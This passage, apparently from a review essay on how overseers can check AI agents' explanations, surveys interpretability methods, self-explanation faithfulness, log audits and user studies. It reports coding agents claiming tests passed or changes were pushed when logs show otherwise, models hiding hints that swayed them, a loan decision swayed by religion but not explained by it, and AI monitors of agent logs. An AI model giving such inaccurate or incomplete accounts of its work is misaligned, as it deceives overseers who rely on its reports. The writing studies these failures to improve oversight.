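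The other reply is to require the description to predict new cases. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that, in a minimal sense, a network implements any algorithm for which a map exists, since the map shows how to control the network, but they deny that every such algorithm explains the network's behaviour. In their example, a child sees two shapes and two faces and can tell whether the pairs are alike, in that both match or both differ. If the child does this by comparing the items within each pair and then comparing the results, the child should also be able to do it with arrows. If the child can't, that description was too general.

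Geiger and colleagues also say that Sutter's team found the required maps strikingly hard to learn. That is true of one algorithm in the matching task, where the score stayed near 50%. But the team learned maps for the other algorithms, so the difficulty of learning a map is not much protection.

Testing a map on new cases works better. Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names, and it scored low on sentences with different names. But maps did carry over to new examples of the kind they were trained on, so the new cases have to differ in some real way from the old ones. Geiger and colleagues report a more positive result from Huang and colleagues, who used only linear maps to locate meaningful variables in models. Finding these variables helped predict how the models would behave on variants of a task, such as comparing prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian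 dollars.

Prediction is the more useful of the two requirements for an overseer, who wants to know what an agent will do on the next page when deciding whether to let it continue. A description that fits only the runs used to find it can't help with that, even if its map is simple.

### Attribution graphs

Swap tests need someone to propose an algorithm first. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method that starts from the network and builds a description upwards. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain the method, and Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, apply it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. It works as follows:

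1. The neurons of a language model tend to do several unrelated jobs, so the researchers train a replacement for them. Its units, called features, more often respond to one recognisable idea. The replacement for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.
2. For one prompt and one word (or part of a word) of output, a program calculates how strongly each active feature affected the others and the output. The result is an attribution graph, with features as its nodes.
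3. The program removes the nodes and links that matter least. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes while explaining 20% less of the behaviour.
4. The researchers read through examples of text that activate each remaining feature, give the features names, and group related ones by hand into "supernodes".
5. They suppress or swap these groups in the original model to check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

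People choose the level of abstraction in the fourth step. After the automatic pruning, a graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of links, far too many for an overseer. The final diagram may have fewer than a dozen boxes. The researchers call these diagrams "subjectively determined simplifications", but they fix the groups before running the checks, so they can't adjust the groups to fit the results.

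In one example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram shows "Dallas" leading to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together leading to "Austin". To check this path, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This intervention is the same kind of test as swapping the 3 for the 9, applied to a group of features that people had named.

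The diagram leaves out a direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin", which shows that the model partly takes a shortcut. The name "Texas" also hides the fact that one of the features grouped under it responds mainly to Texas law and government. The graphs take as given which earlier words the model draws information from, and don't explain why it draws on those. They also contain error terms, which nobody can interpret, for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.

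Those errors can be large. The best replacement for a small test model picked the same next word as the original for only half of the prompts in a sample that excluded easy ones. Error terms correct the output for any single prompt, but the replacement may still reach it differently from the original.

In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) object in general to explaining one model with a second, simpler one. They argue that if the second model were completely faithful, the first would no longer be a black box, so the second must be either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. Their main target is explanations meant to win users' trust, and they see a legitimate role for technical analysis of a model's workings. Still, the objection applies to a replacement model, because it is a simpler model used to explain the original. The interventions on the original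 model partly answer the objection, because they test particular claims in a graph even when the replacement is imperfect, but they can't show that the graph includes everything important.

Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. A trained reader usually needs one to two hours to get the overall picture from one graph. Each graph explains a single word or part of a word, and an agent that browses several websites produces thousands of those. The method suits a specialist investigating one suspicious output much better than a user waiting to approve a payment. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that the method would quite likely miss computations that matter for safety, so an overseer shouldn't take a graph with nothing alarming in it as a sign that nothing is wrong.

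### How Claude added 36 and 59

One graph shows what can happen when a high-level description comes only from the model itself. Asked for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 95. The graph shows two paths working in parallel. One estimated the answer at about 92. The other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it said it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method taught in schools. Nothing in the graph matched this. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do them through a separate process that shaped its internal calculations.

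"Claude added 36 and 59" is true, but the more detailed "Claude added the last digits and carried the 1" is, as far as the graph shows, false. An overseer who asked for a lower-level explanation would have been given a false statement in place of a true one, and checking the answer wouldn't have revealed this, because 95 is correct. This example comes from one small model that had to answer in one word. A model that writes out its working before it answers may well use what it wrote.

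The traced description was also accurate in a test on new cases, which the carrying story does not cover. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in many other texts, including a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so adding 36 gives a year ending in 5, and the model predicted 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two 9s, the prediction became 1998.

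### Describing an AI system by its goals

The highest-level explanations of an action describe what the system was trying to do. They are short, stay true when the system changes its plan, and fit how people already explain behaviour. List notes that courts, economists and historians all treat people as agents who choose between options in pursuit of goals, and would have to replace their whole way of explaining things if they stopped. A judge, for example, needs this view of people to distinguish a planned crime from harm done while sleepwalking. List argues that people should describe an AI system in the same way if there are good explanatory reasons to do so, whatever it is made of.

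List also requires an agent's beliefs and desires to make a difference to what it does. This is a causal claim, so an intervention can test it. Lindsey and colleagues ran a similar test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku had to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Before the model began the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active. It normally ended the line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed that plan, it wrote a different line that led to "habit". The explanation that it chose its words in order to end on "rabbit" therefore describes something that affected the output. However, the researchers found such plans in only about half of the poems they examined, and finishing a line is a much smaller goal than those of an agent that works for hours.

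Goals also let us call something a mistake. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows a simple algorithm except on one input, which it gets wrong. A second algorithm with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but it would treat the wrong output as correct, while the simpler algorithm shows that the network misclassified the input. Overseers usually need the simpler description, because their job is to compare what a system did with what it should have done. A slightly less accurate description can be better for this purpose, provided someone has shown that it is nearly right.

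The case against goal-level descriptions resembles the objection from unrestricted maps. If we have enough freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute to a system, almost any behaviour fits almost any goal. When the aquarium agent left the residency box unticked, its behaviour was consistent with wanting the price for visitors, wanting the right price for this family but believing that they lived elsewhere, or wanting to finish in as few clicks as possible.

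New cases can again narrow down the possible explanations. The agent made the opposite assumption on the children's museum website, which counts against both a general aim of finding prices for visitors and a settled belief that the family lived out of state. The agent may still have wanted to save clicks, but the page's layout could also explain its behavior more simply, without any goal.

Explaining a model's behavior by a single goal can also hide a conflict between its mechanisms. Lindsey and colleagues found several mechanisms working in parallel on almost every prompt they examined. When a user tricked the model into starting to answer a harmful request, some of these mechanisms pushed it to comply and others pushed it to refuse. "It was trying to help" would describe only the mechanisms that pushed it to comply, and give an overseer no reason to expect a refusal the next time.

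An overseer can run a rough version of these tests without looking inside the network. For example, the user could leave the aquarium's page unchanged and add to the instruction that the family lives in Seattle. If the agent then ticks the box, its understanding of the task affected the price. If it still leaves the box unticked, its goal is a poor explanation of the price.

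## When the chosen level leaves out the decisive factor

An explanation can be true and still omit the decisive factor, as when the aquarium agent describes its plan but doesn't mention that it guessed the youth price. An explanation can also fail because it is false or because the agent has no access to the decisive factor, and each of these three failures needs a different remedy.

### Omission, falsehood and lack of access

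If the explanation only omits the guess, a follow-up question may reveal it. A false explanation, such as "I read the youth price on the ticket page", is harder to deal with because asking for more detail can produce more false detail, as when Claude described carrying the 1. The overseer has to check the explanation against something else, such as a screenshot.

The agent may also lack access to the decisive factor. Suppose the page's layout led it to treat the family as visitors, and it can't detect that influence. No follow-up question will get the right answer, and the agent may well give a plausible wrong one. Someone has to discover the influence from outside, and the comparison with the children's museum website was a first step.

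Having access to a factor doesn't guarantee that a model will mention it. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, asked two small language models whether a phrase added to a question had changed their answer. At first, their judgments barely correlated with the truth. Training raised the correlation to over 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the phrases in their explanations. The explanations improved only after a different kind of training, which rewarded the models for mentioning a phrase if it had changed the answer and leaving it out if it hadn't.

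A model can leave out the decisive factor without intending to hide it. It may have picked up the human habit of omitting what the listener is assumed to know. Kunz and Kuhlmann give the example "He wears shorts because he is in Malta", which doesn't mention that Malta is warm. An influence can also be too diffuse to appear in any one step. *Thought Branches* (2025) raises the possibility that a suggested answer subtly biases a model's reasoning, and that this bias builds up mostly without appearing in the text. Researchers have also found that models can produce deliberately misleading explanations. But as Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, an unmentioned factor undermines oversight whether or not the model concealed it on purpose.

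### Why an explanation can't certify its own level

An overseer would like to know from the explanation itself that nothing decisive is missing. There is a short argument that this is impossible:

1. Every usable explanation omits some of the causes of an action.
2. Whether an omitted cause is decisive depends on the overseer's standards.
3. The explanation alone does not show what it omits.
4. So no explanation can certify that its own level of abstraction was right.

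The first premise is hard to deny for an AI agent, and mentioning every factor wouldn't help anyway. *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) discusses a model that explains each answer by repeating the whole question. Its explanations contain every factor in the question but don't show which ones mattered. Very simple programs are the nearest to an exception. If a program refuses every loan above a fixed limit, its whole rule fits in one sentence, though that sentence leaves out why the bank chose the limit.

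The user study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues supports the second premise. One participant noticed that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and considered that "probably good enough". Someone using the same list to avoid tuna would need all six. Other participants changed their minds about what they wanted after seeing some of the results, so one person's standards can also shift during a task.

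An overseer could try to prevent this by writing the standards down in advance and having the agent report on each one, much as the nurse-scheduling program checks its assignments against 20 written rules. This works well for narrow tasks with settled standards, and the argument is much weaker for them. But an explanation that covers everything on the list can't show that the list is complete, because the list came from the overseer.

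On the third premise, Siegel and colleagues give an example. They asked the language model Qwen2.5-72B whether a sentence about an older man sweeping the ground while someone entered a building implied that the man was outdoors. The model gave a 99.8% probability that the sentence left this open. When they changed "the building" to "the greyish building", the model gave a 93.8% probability that the man was outdoors, and explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors. Nobody could tell from that explanation that the word "greyish" had changed the answer.

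Explanations can reveal some of their own gaps. A statement like "I couldn't find the youth price" is very useful to an overseer, but "I have listed all my assumptions" can itself be wrong. Strained reasoning can also be a sign that something unmentioned influenced the answer. In an example from *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), a model given a hint about the answer reinterpreted an "electrical path" as a physical path that had to stay unobstructed. A careful reader could spot the bad step and distrust the answer, but would not learn about the hint.

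An explanation cannot certify that its own level was right, but it can be evidence that it was. If tests have shown that an agent nearly always reports its guesses, then an explanation that mentions no guess is a good reason to think the agent made none. However, the overseer knows from the tests, not from the explanation, that the agent reports its guesses. This limit applies to detailed explanations as much as to high-level ones, since even a detailed explanation leaves something out. Certification therefore has to come from another source, and an obvious candidate is a record that the agent did not write.

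### Comparing agents' reports with their logs

Coding agents leave such a record because the software that runs them logs every tool call, meaning each time an agent reads a file, edits one or runs a command. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared these logs with the agents' self-reports, the closing messages in which they describe their work. It covered 355,942 tool calls from 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects.

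The typical session had 59 actions, and the typical report contained four claims. In the 5,115 sessions where the comparison was possible, the average report referred to about 9% of the agent's actions. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also had a language model read each report and list the kinds of action the report implied, such as reading, writing or running commands. They scored each list from 0 to 1 by how well its counts matched the log, and the average score was 0.20.

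Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are. The method matches each claim to at most one action, so four claims can cover at most 7% of 59 actions. A sentence such as "I updated all twelve test files" would count as mentioning one edit and omitting eleven, although it describes all twelve at a higher level. The reconstruction score has a similar problem. A reader who correctly listed four of the 59 actions and nothing else would score

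2 × 4 / (4 + 59) ≈ 0.13.

The figures therefore confirm that reports leave out most of the process, but they can't show whether the omitted actions mattered.

Incomplete reports weren't much of a warning sign for overseers. Reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code. The abstract describes this as no dependence at all. The difference is statistically significant but far too small for an overseer to notice.

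### "All tests pass"

The individual cases are more worrying than the averages. One agent reported "All tests pass," but the twelve actions in its log were all file reads or text searches through the test files, so it had never run the tests. Another agent reported creating a pull request, which is a proposal to merge new code, but according to its log, it had only inspected an earlier test run and read some files. A third claimed to have pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but its log contained no push.

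A developer deciding whether to accept the code would want to know that no tests had run, but a more detailed report might still have omitted this. Someone discovered it by checking the log for a command that runs tests and finding none. About a third of all the claims in the reports were of this kind, describing an outcome, such as a fixed bug, instead of an action. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that an interface could flag any outcome that no action in the log verified.

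Nobody knows how common such unsupported claims are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used a language model to judge whether the log supported each claim, and it found no support for 35% of them. When a human coder checked 99 of these judgments, the two agreed only 56% of the time, and the model accepted 67% of the claims compared with the coder's 36%. The researchers sensibly draw no conclusion from the 35%. The same model also helped match claims to actions for the 9% figure, but there its leniency would make reports look more complete than they were. The study covers only coding, and 83% of the sessions used a single product, Claude Code.

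### Reports that drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start, and in this study they dropped about 28% of their planned steps. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the report then described what the agent had done or what it had planned to do. They turned the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the report (*R*) into sequences of action types. LCS stands for the longest sequence of steps that two of these have in common, in the same order, and |*P*| is the number of steps in the plan. They then calculated

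divergence = 1 − LCS(*P*, *L*) / |*P*|

drift = [LCS(*R*, *P*) − LCS(*R*, *L*)] / |*R*|.

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, edit it and run the tests. It reads the code, edits it, reads it again and stops, but reports completing all three planned steps. The log contains two of those steps, so divergence is 1/3. The report shares three steps with the plan and two with the log, so drift is also 1/3. Positive drift means that the report is closer to the plan than to the log.

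In 2,327 sessions, reports did not generally favour the plan, and the median drift was zero. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report tended to resemble that plan, with a correlation of 0.55 between divergence and drift. If this is right, a report that matches the plan is poor evidence that the agent followed it.

Part of the correlation comes from the definitions, though. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan. Anything the report shares with the plan is then also in the log, so drift can't be positive. The more planned steps are missing from the log, the higher drift can go. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that the relationship hardly changed when they allowed for the lengths of the three sequences, but allowing for length doesn't remove this built-in link. Repeating the calculation with reports from unrelated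 sessions would show how much of the 0.55 the definitions leave unexplained.

### Can a monitor find what the report left out?

A log reveals an omission only if someone reads it, and few people will read 59 entries to check four sentences. Another AI system could read the log instead. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models as monitors on 100 real coding sessions in which the user had objected to something the agent did. The monitors saw only the record up to the objection and had to identify the decision the user should check.

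The best monitor scored 0.52 out of 1 for agreement with the decision that human reviewers had confirmed. Monitors found less in longer records. Three of the models pointed to at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of sessions in the shortest third, but only 42% in the longest third. Grouping the record by task and linking each action to the request behind it raised the figure for the longest sessions by about 11 percentage points.

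These scores may be somewhat too low because each session has only one reference decision, so a monitor that flagged a different real problem could get no credit. Sun and colleagues also describe five research tasks in which monitoring worked. In one, an agent's checks of an outside service had passed, but the monitor found that the agent had reused a saved response and never contacted the service.

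Logs also have a level of abstraction. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a record of a call to an outside service doesn't show who authorised it, or whether anyone independently checked the result. A log of actions also doesn't show why the agent chose them. It could show that the aquarium agent never ticked the residency box, but it would take an experiment to find out whether the page's layout was the reason.

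### Hints that models use but don't mention

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, mention what influenced them. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

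Young repeated the experiment with 12 newer or comparable models whose weights are public. Each model answered 498 questions, first without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint pointing to a wrong answer. For example, one hint said that a Stanford professor thought that answer was correct, and another said that it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. If a model switched to the suggested answer, Young counted it as influenced and had a second language model judge whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

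| Model | Influenced answers that acknowledged the hint | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25% | Anthropic, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39% | Anthropic, 2025 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | Young, 2026 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | Young, 2026 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | Young, 2026 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | Young, 2026 |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | Young, 2026 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | Young, 2026 |

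The two results for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the measured acknowledgment rate depends on the method. Young used more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the company serving the model may have updated it. The rate also depends on how responses are judged. For the professor hint, it was 54% under one method of judging and 97% under another. The exact percentages are unreliable, but no model acknowledged every hint under either method.

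How often models acknowledged a hint also depended heavily on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 79% of the hints about unauthorised access, but only 36% of those claiming that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation. Somewhat reassuringly, models most often mentioned the hint that an overseer would most object to, but they often did so only in their reasoning, which many users never read.

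In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the reasoning and the final answer separately for words connected with the hint. Among 10,506 influenced cases, the results were:

- 32.4% mentioned the hint in both the reasoning and the answer
- 55.4% mentioned it only in the reasoning
- 0.5% mentioned it only in the answer
- 11.8% mentioned it in neither

None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 influenced answers contained any of the search words, although its reasoning did in 93% of cases. Final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, so any summary would produce some of this gap. The search is also crude, since its word lists include "source" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons, and it misses paraphrases. Young suggests that training is responsible. If developers reward a model only for its final answers, it may learn to leave out mentions that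 would look suspicious there but keep them in its reasoning, where they are useful.

In the 55.4% of cases where the reasoning mentions a hint that the answer leaves out, an overseer can find the hint by reading the reasoning. In the 11.8% where neither mentions it, reading won't reveal the hint, so the overseer needs another approach. Young knew about those hints only because he had put them there himself.

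### Changing one factor at a time

Overseers can use the same method to test for a hidden factor in an ordinary decision. They run the system twice, changing only the suspected factor, and compare the two actions and the two explanations.

Cheah and colleagues illustrate this by asking whether Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report, did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose a model answers "to be helpful" and explains that staying late is generous. The researchers then add that Jordan stayed late "secretly", and the model switches to "to take credit". A faithful explanation would now mention the secrecy. An explanation that still mentions only generosity leaves out the factor that changed the answer.

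For the aquarium task, the family could tick the residency box before the agent starts. Assume again that residents save $5 on each of the twelve tickets. If the agent's figure falls by $60 while its explanation remains "I added up the tickets and subtracted the pass", residency affected the figure and the explanation left that out. If neither changes, the box probably made no difference in this case.

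One comparison is weak evidence of how well a system explains itself in general, so researchers repeat the test with many factors. The simplest score is the share of influential factors that the explanations mention, but a model that repeats the whole question scores 100%. Siegel and colleagues therefore also measure the correlation between whether a factor changes the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. In the following invented example, 10 of 100 factors change the answer.

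| Explanations | Influential factors mentioned, out of 10 | Other factors mentioned, out of 90 | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 5 | 1 | 50% | 0.62 |
| Detailed | 8 | 20 | 80% | 0.39 |
| Repeat everything | 10 | 90 | 100% | 0 |

The brief explanations get the best correlation even though they miss half of the influential factors. Siegel and colleagues found the same effect in real models. Few of the words they inserted changed an answer, so unnecessary mentions lowered the correlation more than omissions did. Omissions may matter more to an overseer, since reading about an irrelevant factor takes a moment, while missing a decisive one could mean approving a bad action. Developers who train models to maximise this correlation could get explanations too short for oversight.

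Siegel and colleagues tested 75 models and found that larger, more capable ones gave more faithful explanations. But the tasks were common-sense questions, where a model had little reason to rely on anything a person would disapprove of. They caution that explanations might be less faithful in the cases that oversight is meant to catch.

### Looking for factors nobody suspected

Someone has to think of a factor before they can change it. Arcuschin and colleagues automated this step by having a language model read a small sample of cases, such as loan applications, and suggest factors that might affect the decision. A program then creates pairs of applications that differ in one of these factors and gives both to the system it is testing.

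In one pair of applications, the only difference was a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one application and approved the other, and didn't cite religion in either explanation. It justified the rejection by saying that the applicant's debts were too high for their income, and the approval by saying that good credit outweighed the same debts. Each explanation looks reasonable by itself, so an overseer would have to compare the two cases to notice the problem.

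A single reversal could be due to chance, so the program counts reversals in both directions across many pairs. If religion made no difference, the two directions should be about equally common. Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

To check the method, the researchers told another model, Gemma 3 27B, to favour or penalise certain factors without revealing this in its reasoning. The program detected 34 of 40 such instructions and raised no false alarms in 40 cases where the model stated its preference openly.

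The test finds influences, but the overseer still has to decide whether they are acceptable. One model favoured job candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description didn't mention languages. An employer with Spanish-speaking customers might want that preference, while another might consider it unfair.

It can also be hard to change just one factor. A new first name may suggest a different ethnicity as well as a different gender, and Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42% of the proposed factors because the altered applications differed in other ways too. The test also misses a factor when another one is enough to produce the same decision. If a bank's system would reject an applicant for either their debts or their postcode alone, changing only the postcode will not change the decision.

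Despite these limits, intervening is the better test, just as swaps are a better test than probes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes a similar point about tools that describe a network's internal state in words. A second program may be able to rebuild the state from a description that is wrong about what the state does.

Agents are harder to test this way than systems that make a single decision. Websites change between runs, and a small difference early on can change the agent's later actions, so the tester needs many runs to separate the factor's effect from chance. Testers also can't repeat a real payment or file deletion to see what the agent would have done otherwise, so they have to test those actions on a copy of the website or files before the overseer has to approve the real action.

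## What overseers catch with more and less detail

An overseer deciding whether to accept an agent's work rarely has time to run experiments on it, and usually has to judge from the explanation on the screen. Whether more detail helps depends partly on what researchers measure. They have looked at four main outcomes:

- accuracy: how often people judge the system's output correctly
- time: how long they take to decide
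- confidence: how sure they are of their judgement
- satisfaction: how much they like the explanation or trust the system

An explanation can improve one of these and leave the others unchanged or make them worse. Abstract explanations saved time in the rover method's user study, and contrastive ones raised trust in Winikoff's survey, but neither study gave participants any errors to catch. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveys user studies of explanations and reports that studies with similar aims measure their effects in different ways.

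An overseer's accuracy can also be misleading. Suppose an agent gives ten answers and eight are right. An overseer who accepts them all is correct 80% of the time but catches no errors. An overseer who rejects both wrong answers and two right ones is also correct 80% of the time, but catches every error and only wastes some time on two good answers. The detection rate, the share of wrong outputs that people recognise as wrong, is more useful for oversight. A low detection rate means a lot of overreliance.

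Confidence is useful only if people are less sure when they are mistaken, because their doubt can then prompt them to check again.

### Operators of unmanned vehicles

Military researchers studied these questions before language-model agents existed. In 2014 Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed three levels of transparency. *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, by Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey, describes level 1 as showing what the agent is doing, level 2 as showing why, and level 3 as showing what it will do next. These are kinds of information rather than levels of abstraction, since an agent can describe both its actions and its reasons in more or less detail.

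In *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), participants sent unmanned vehicles on missions while an agent recommended a plan and a backup. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency, and the agent was wrong in three of every eight because of outside information, such as what the commander intended. As transparency increased, participants performed better, trusted the agent more and found it easier to use, with no increase in workload or response time.

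This is one of the clearest results in favour of more information, but it involved errors that explanations are good at exposing. An operator who knew what the commander wanted could notice when the agent's reasons didn't match. The aquarium family can't check an estimated youth price without looking up the real one.

Related work gave similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (2016) reports that transparency improved overall team performance on two interfaces, and that people's trust better matched how trustworthy the agent was. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) found that showing the agent's uncertainty did not raise trust any further.

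More information can also make people less careful. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles and decided whether to accept an agent's suggested route changes. In one experiment, where participants had information only about their current route, seeing the agent's reasoning made them less complacent. Adding further information that left the situation ambiguous made them more complacent again, and their performance fell. In another experiment, where participants also had information about the suggested route, the agent's reasoning had little effect on complacency, perhaps because they could judge the suggestion for themselves.

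A display's level may matter less than it seems to. Daronnat and colleagues had 180 people play a game about defending cities from missiles. Each person saw one of six displays, two for each of Chen's levels. The researchers concluded that level 1 displays led to the best performance. But the two level 1 displays had opposite effects when people used them without an aiming agent. Numbers showing which missile to hit first raised a combined score for hitting threats and avoiding harmless missiles by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, while coloured shapes marking the threats lowered it by 0.04. Two displays at the same level differed about as much as displays at different levels.

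### When a visible model hides its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested transparency on a much larger scale, with 3,800 participants across several experiments. Participants received predictions from models that worked in the same way but were presented differently. Some models used few pieces of information and others more, and only some participants could see how the model worked.

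People who saw a transparent model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. But they were no better at following the model when they should have, and people who could see inside the model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them. Understanding how a system works is therefore different from noticing when it has gone wrong, and a designer who tested only understanding would have chosen the display that led people to miss more mistakes.

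These experiments don't settle how long an explanation should be. A model with more inputs gives people more to read, but also more causes to consider. Most studies change length and content together, so they can't show whether extra words would do harm if they added no new causes.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that extensive earlier research has found that explanations often fail to improve people's comprehension, decisions or ability to judge when to rely on an AI system. They cite a 2024 review of 106 experiments, by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. That review covers many kinds of AI assistance, so it doesn't show which level of detail is best.

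Ma adds that most of the user studies used simple models. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) argues that the amount of detail in an explanation should match the listener's expertise, but also says that there is still no standard way to evaluate explainability. None of this gives much guidance for an agent that takes dozens of steps on the web.

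### Can people check a web agent's work?

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied this directly in three studies of 12 people each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had used agents before. They used Magentic-UI, which records the agent's steps in a trace with summaries and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked, so the figures measure what the person and the agent achieved together.

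| Task | Wrong results among completed attempts |
|---|---|
| Add a pizza to an online basket | 1 of 9 |
| List every tuna appetiser on a recipe site | 5 of 10 |
| Work out the saving from aquarium passes | 10 of 12 |

Noticing an error helps only if the overseer can then act on it. None of the three participants who noticed that the youth price was an estimate went on to get the right answer.

More steps in the trace wouldn't necessarily have exposed the other errors. The participant with the wrong pizza order had added garlic puffs and fries. They read in the log that the basket held three items and believed it, but there were only two. In the recipe task, the agent usually went wrong because it didn't scroll down to a section whose heading was already visible, and a list of actions doesn't include the ones the agent didn't take.

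Nine of the 12 participants found the record wordy, repetitive or hard to divide into meaningful parts. Several had doubts about what the agent was doing but didn't follow them up. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

### A flowchart, citations or a checklist

The researchers then designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another was a short text with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third was a checklist of requirements for the answer, followed by the agent's assumptions. The full trace was always available alongside each display.

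Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the opening study, used these displays to judge finished tasks. With each display, they saw two wrong answers and one right one. They could also say there wasn't enough information, which counted as correct for some tasks.

| Display | Wrong answers recognised | Right answers recognised | Average time | Average preference rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
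| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes | 2.75 |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes | 2.17 |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes | 2.08 |

The checklist had the highest detection rate, but people took about two minutes longer with it. They went back to the full trace eight times with the checklist, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations. They spent some of the extra time working out how the separate requirements fitted into what the agent had done. It is unclear how much of the better detection came from the checklist itself and how much from the extra checking.

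The evidence for this ranking is weak. The percentages correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgements out of 23, so the best and worst displays differ by only six judgements. Each display also had its own set of tasks, and the flowchart's may have been harder.

People may not prefer the display they find most useful. Participants ranked the full trace last for overall preference, at 3.00, but the eight who also ranked the displays by how well they supported checking put it first. A company that asked users only which display they liked might remove the one they considered best for finding errors.

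### The same errors, with more confidence

For the final study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the user to the relevant text and screenshots. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers in each set were wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and pairing of tasks and interfaces.

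Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference of two judgements out of 48. Readers can work out the counts in each category from the published percentages and averages.

| What the participant did | Old trace: judgements | Old trace: confidence out of 7 | New interface: judgements | New interface: confidence out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
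| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | n/a |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and the small gain in accuracy came from no longer rejecting correct ones. Participants caught errors faster, though, in an average of 230 seconds rather than 271.

The change in confidence is more worrying. With the old trace, people who accepted an answer were about 1.4 points more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. With the new interface, they were about equally confident in both cases. People using the old trace had some useful doubt about the wrong answers they accepted, and the new interface seems to have removed it.

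The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand and followed the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly reported in its trace that it had met a requirement, participants saw a tick beside it. This is a realistic test of a summary based on an agent's self-report, but a checklist based on independent checks might have worked better. An automated checklist could also make mistakes that the handmade ones didn't.

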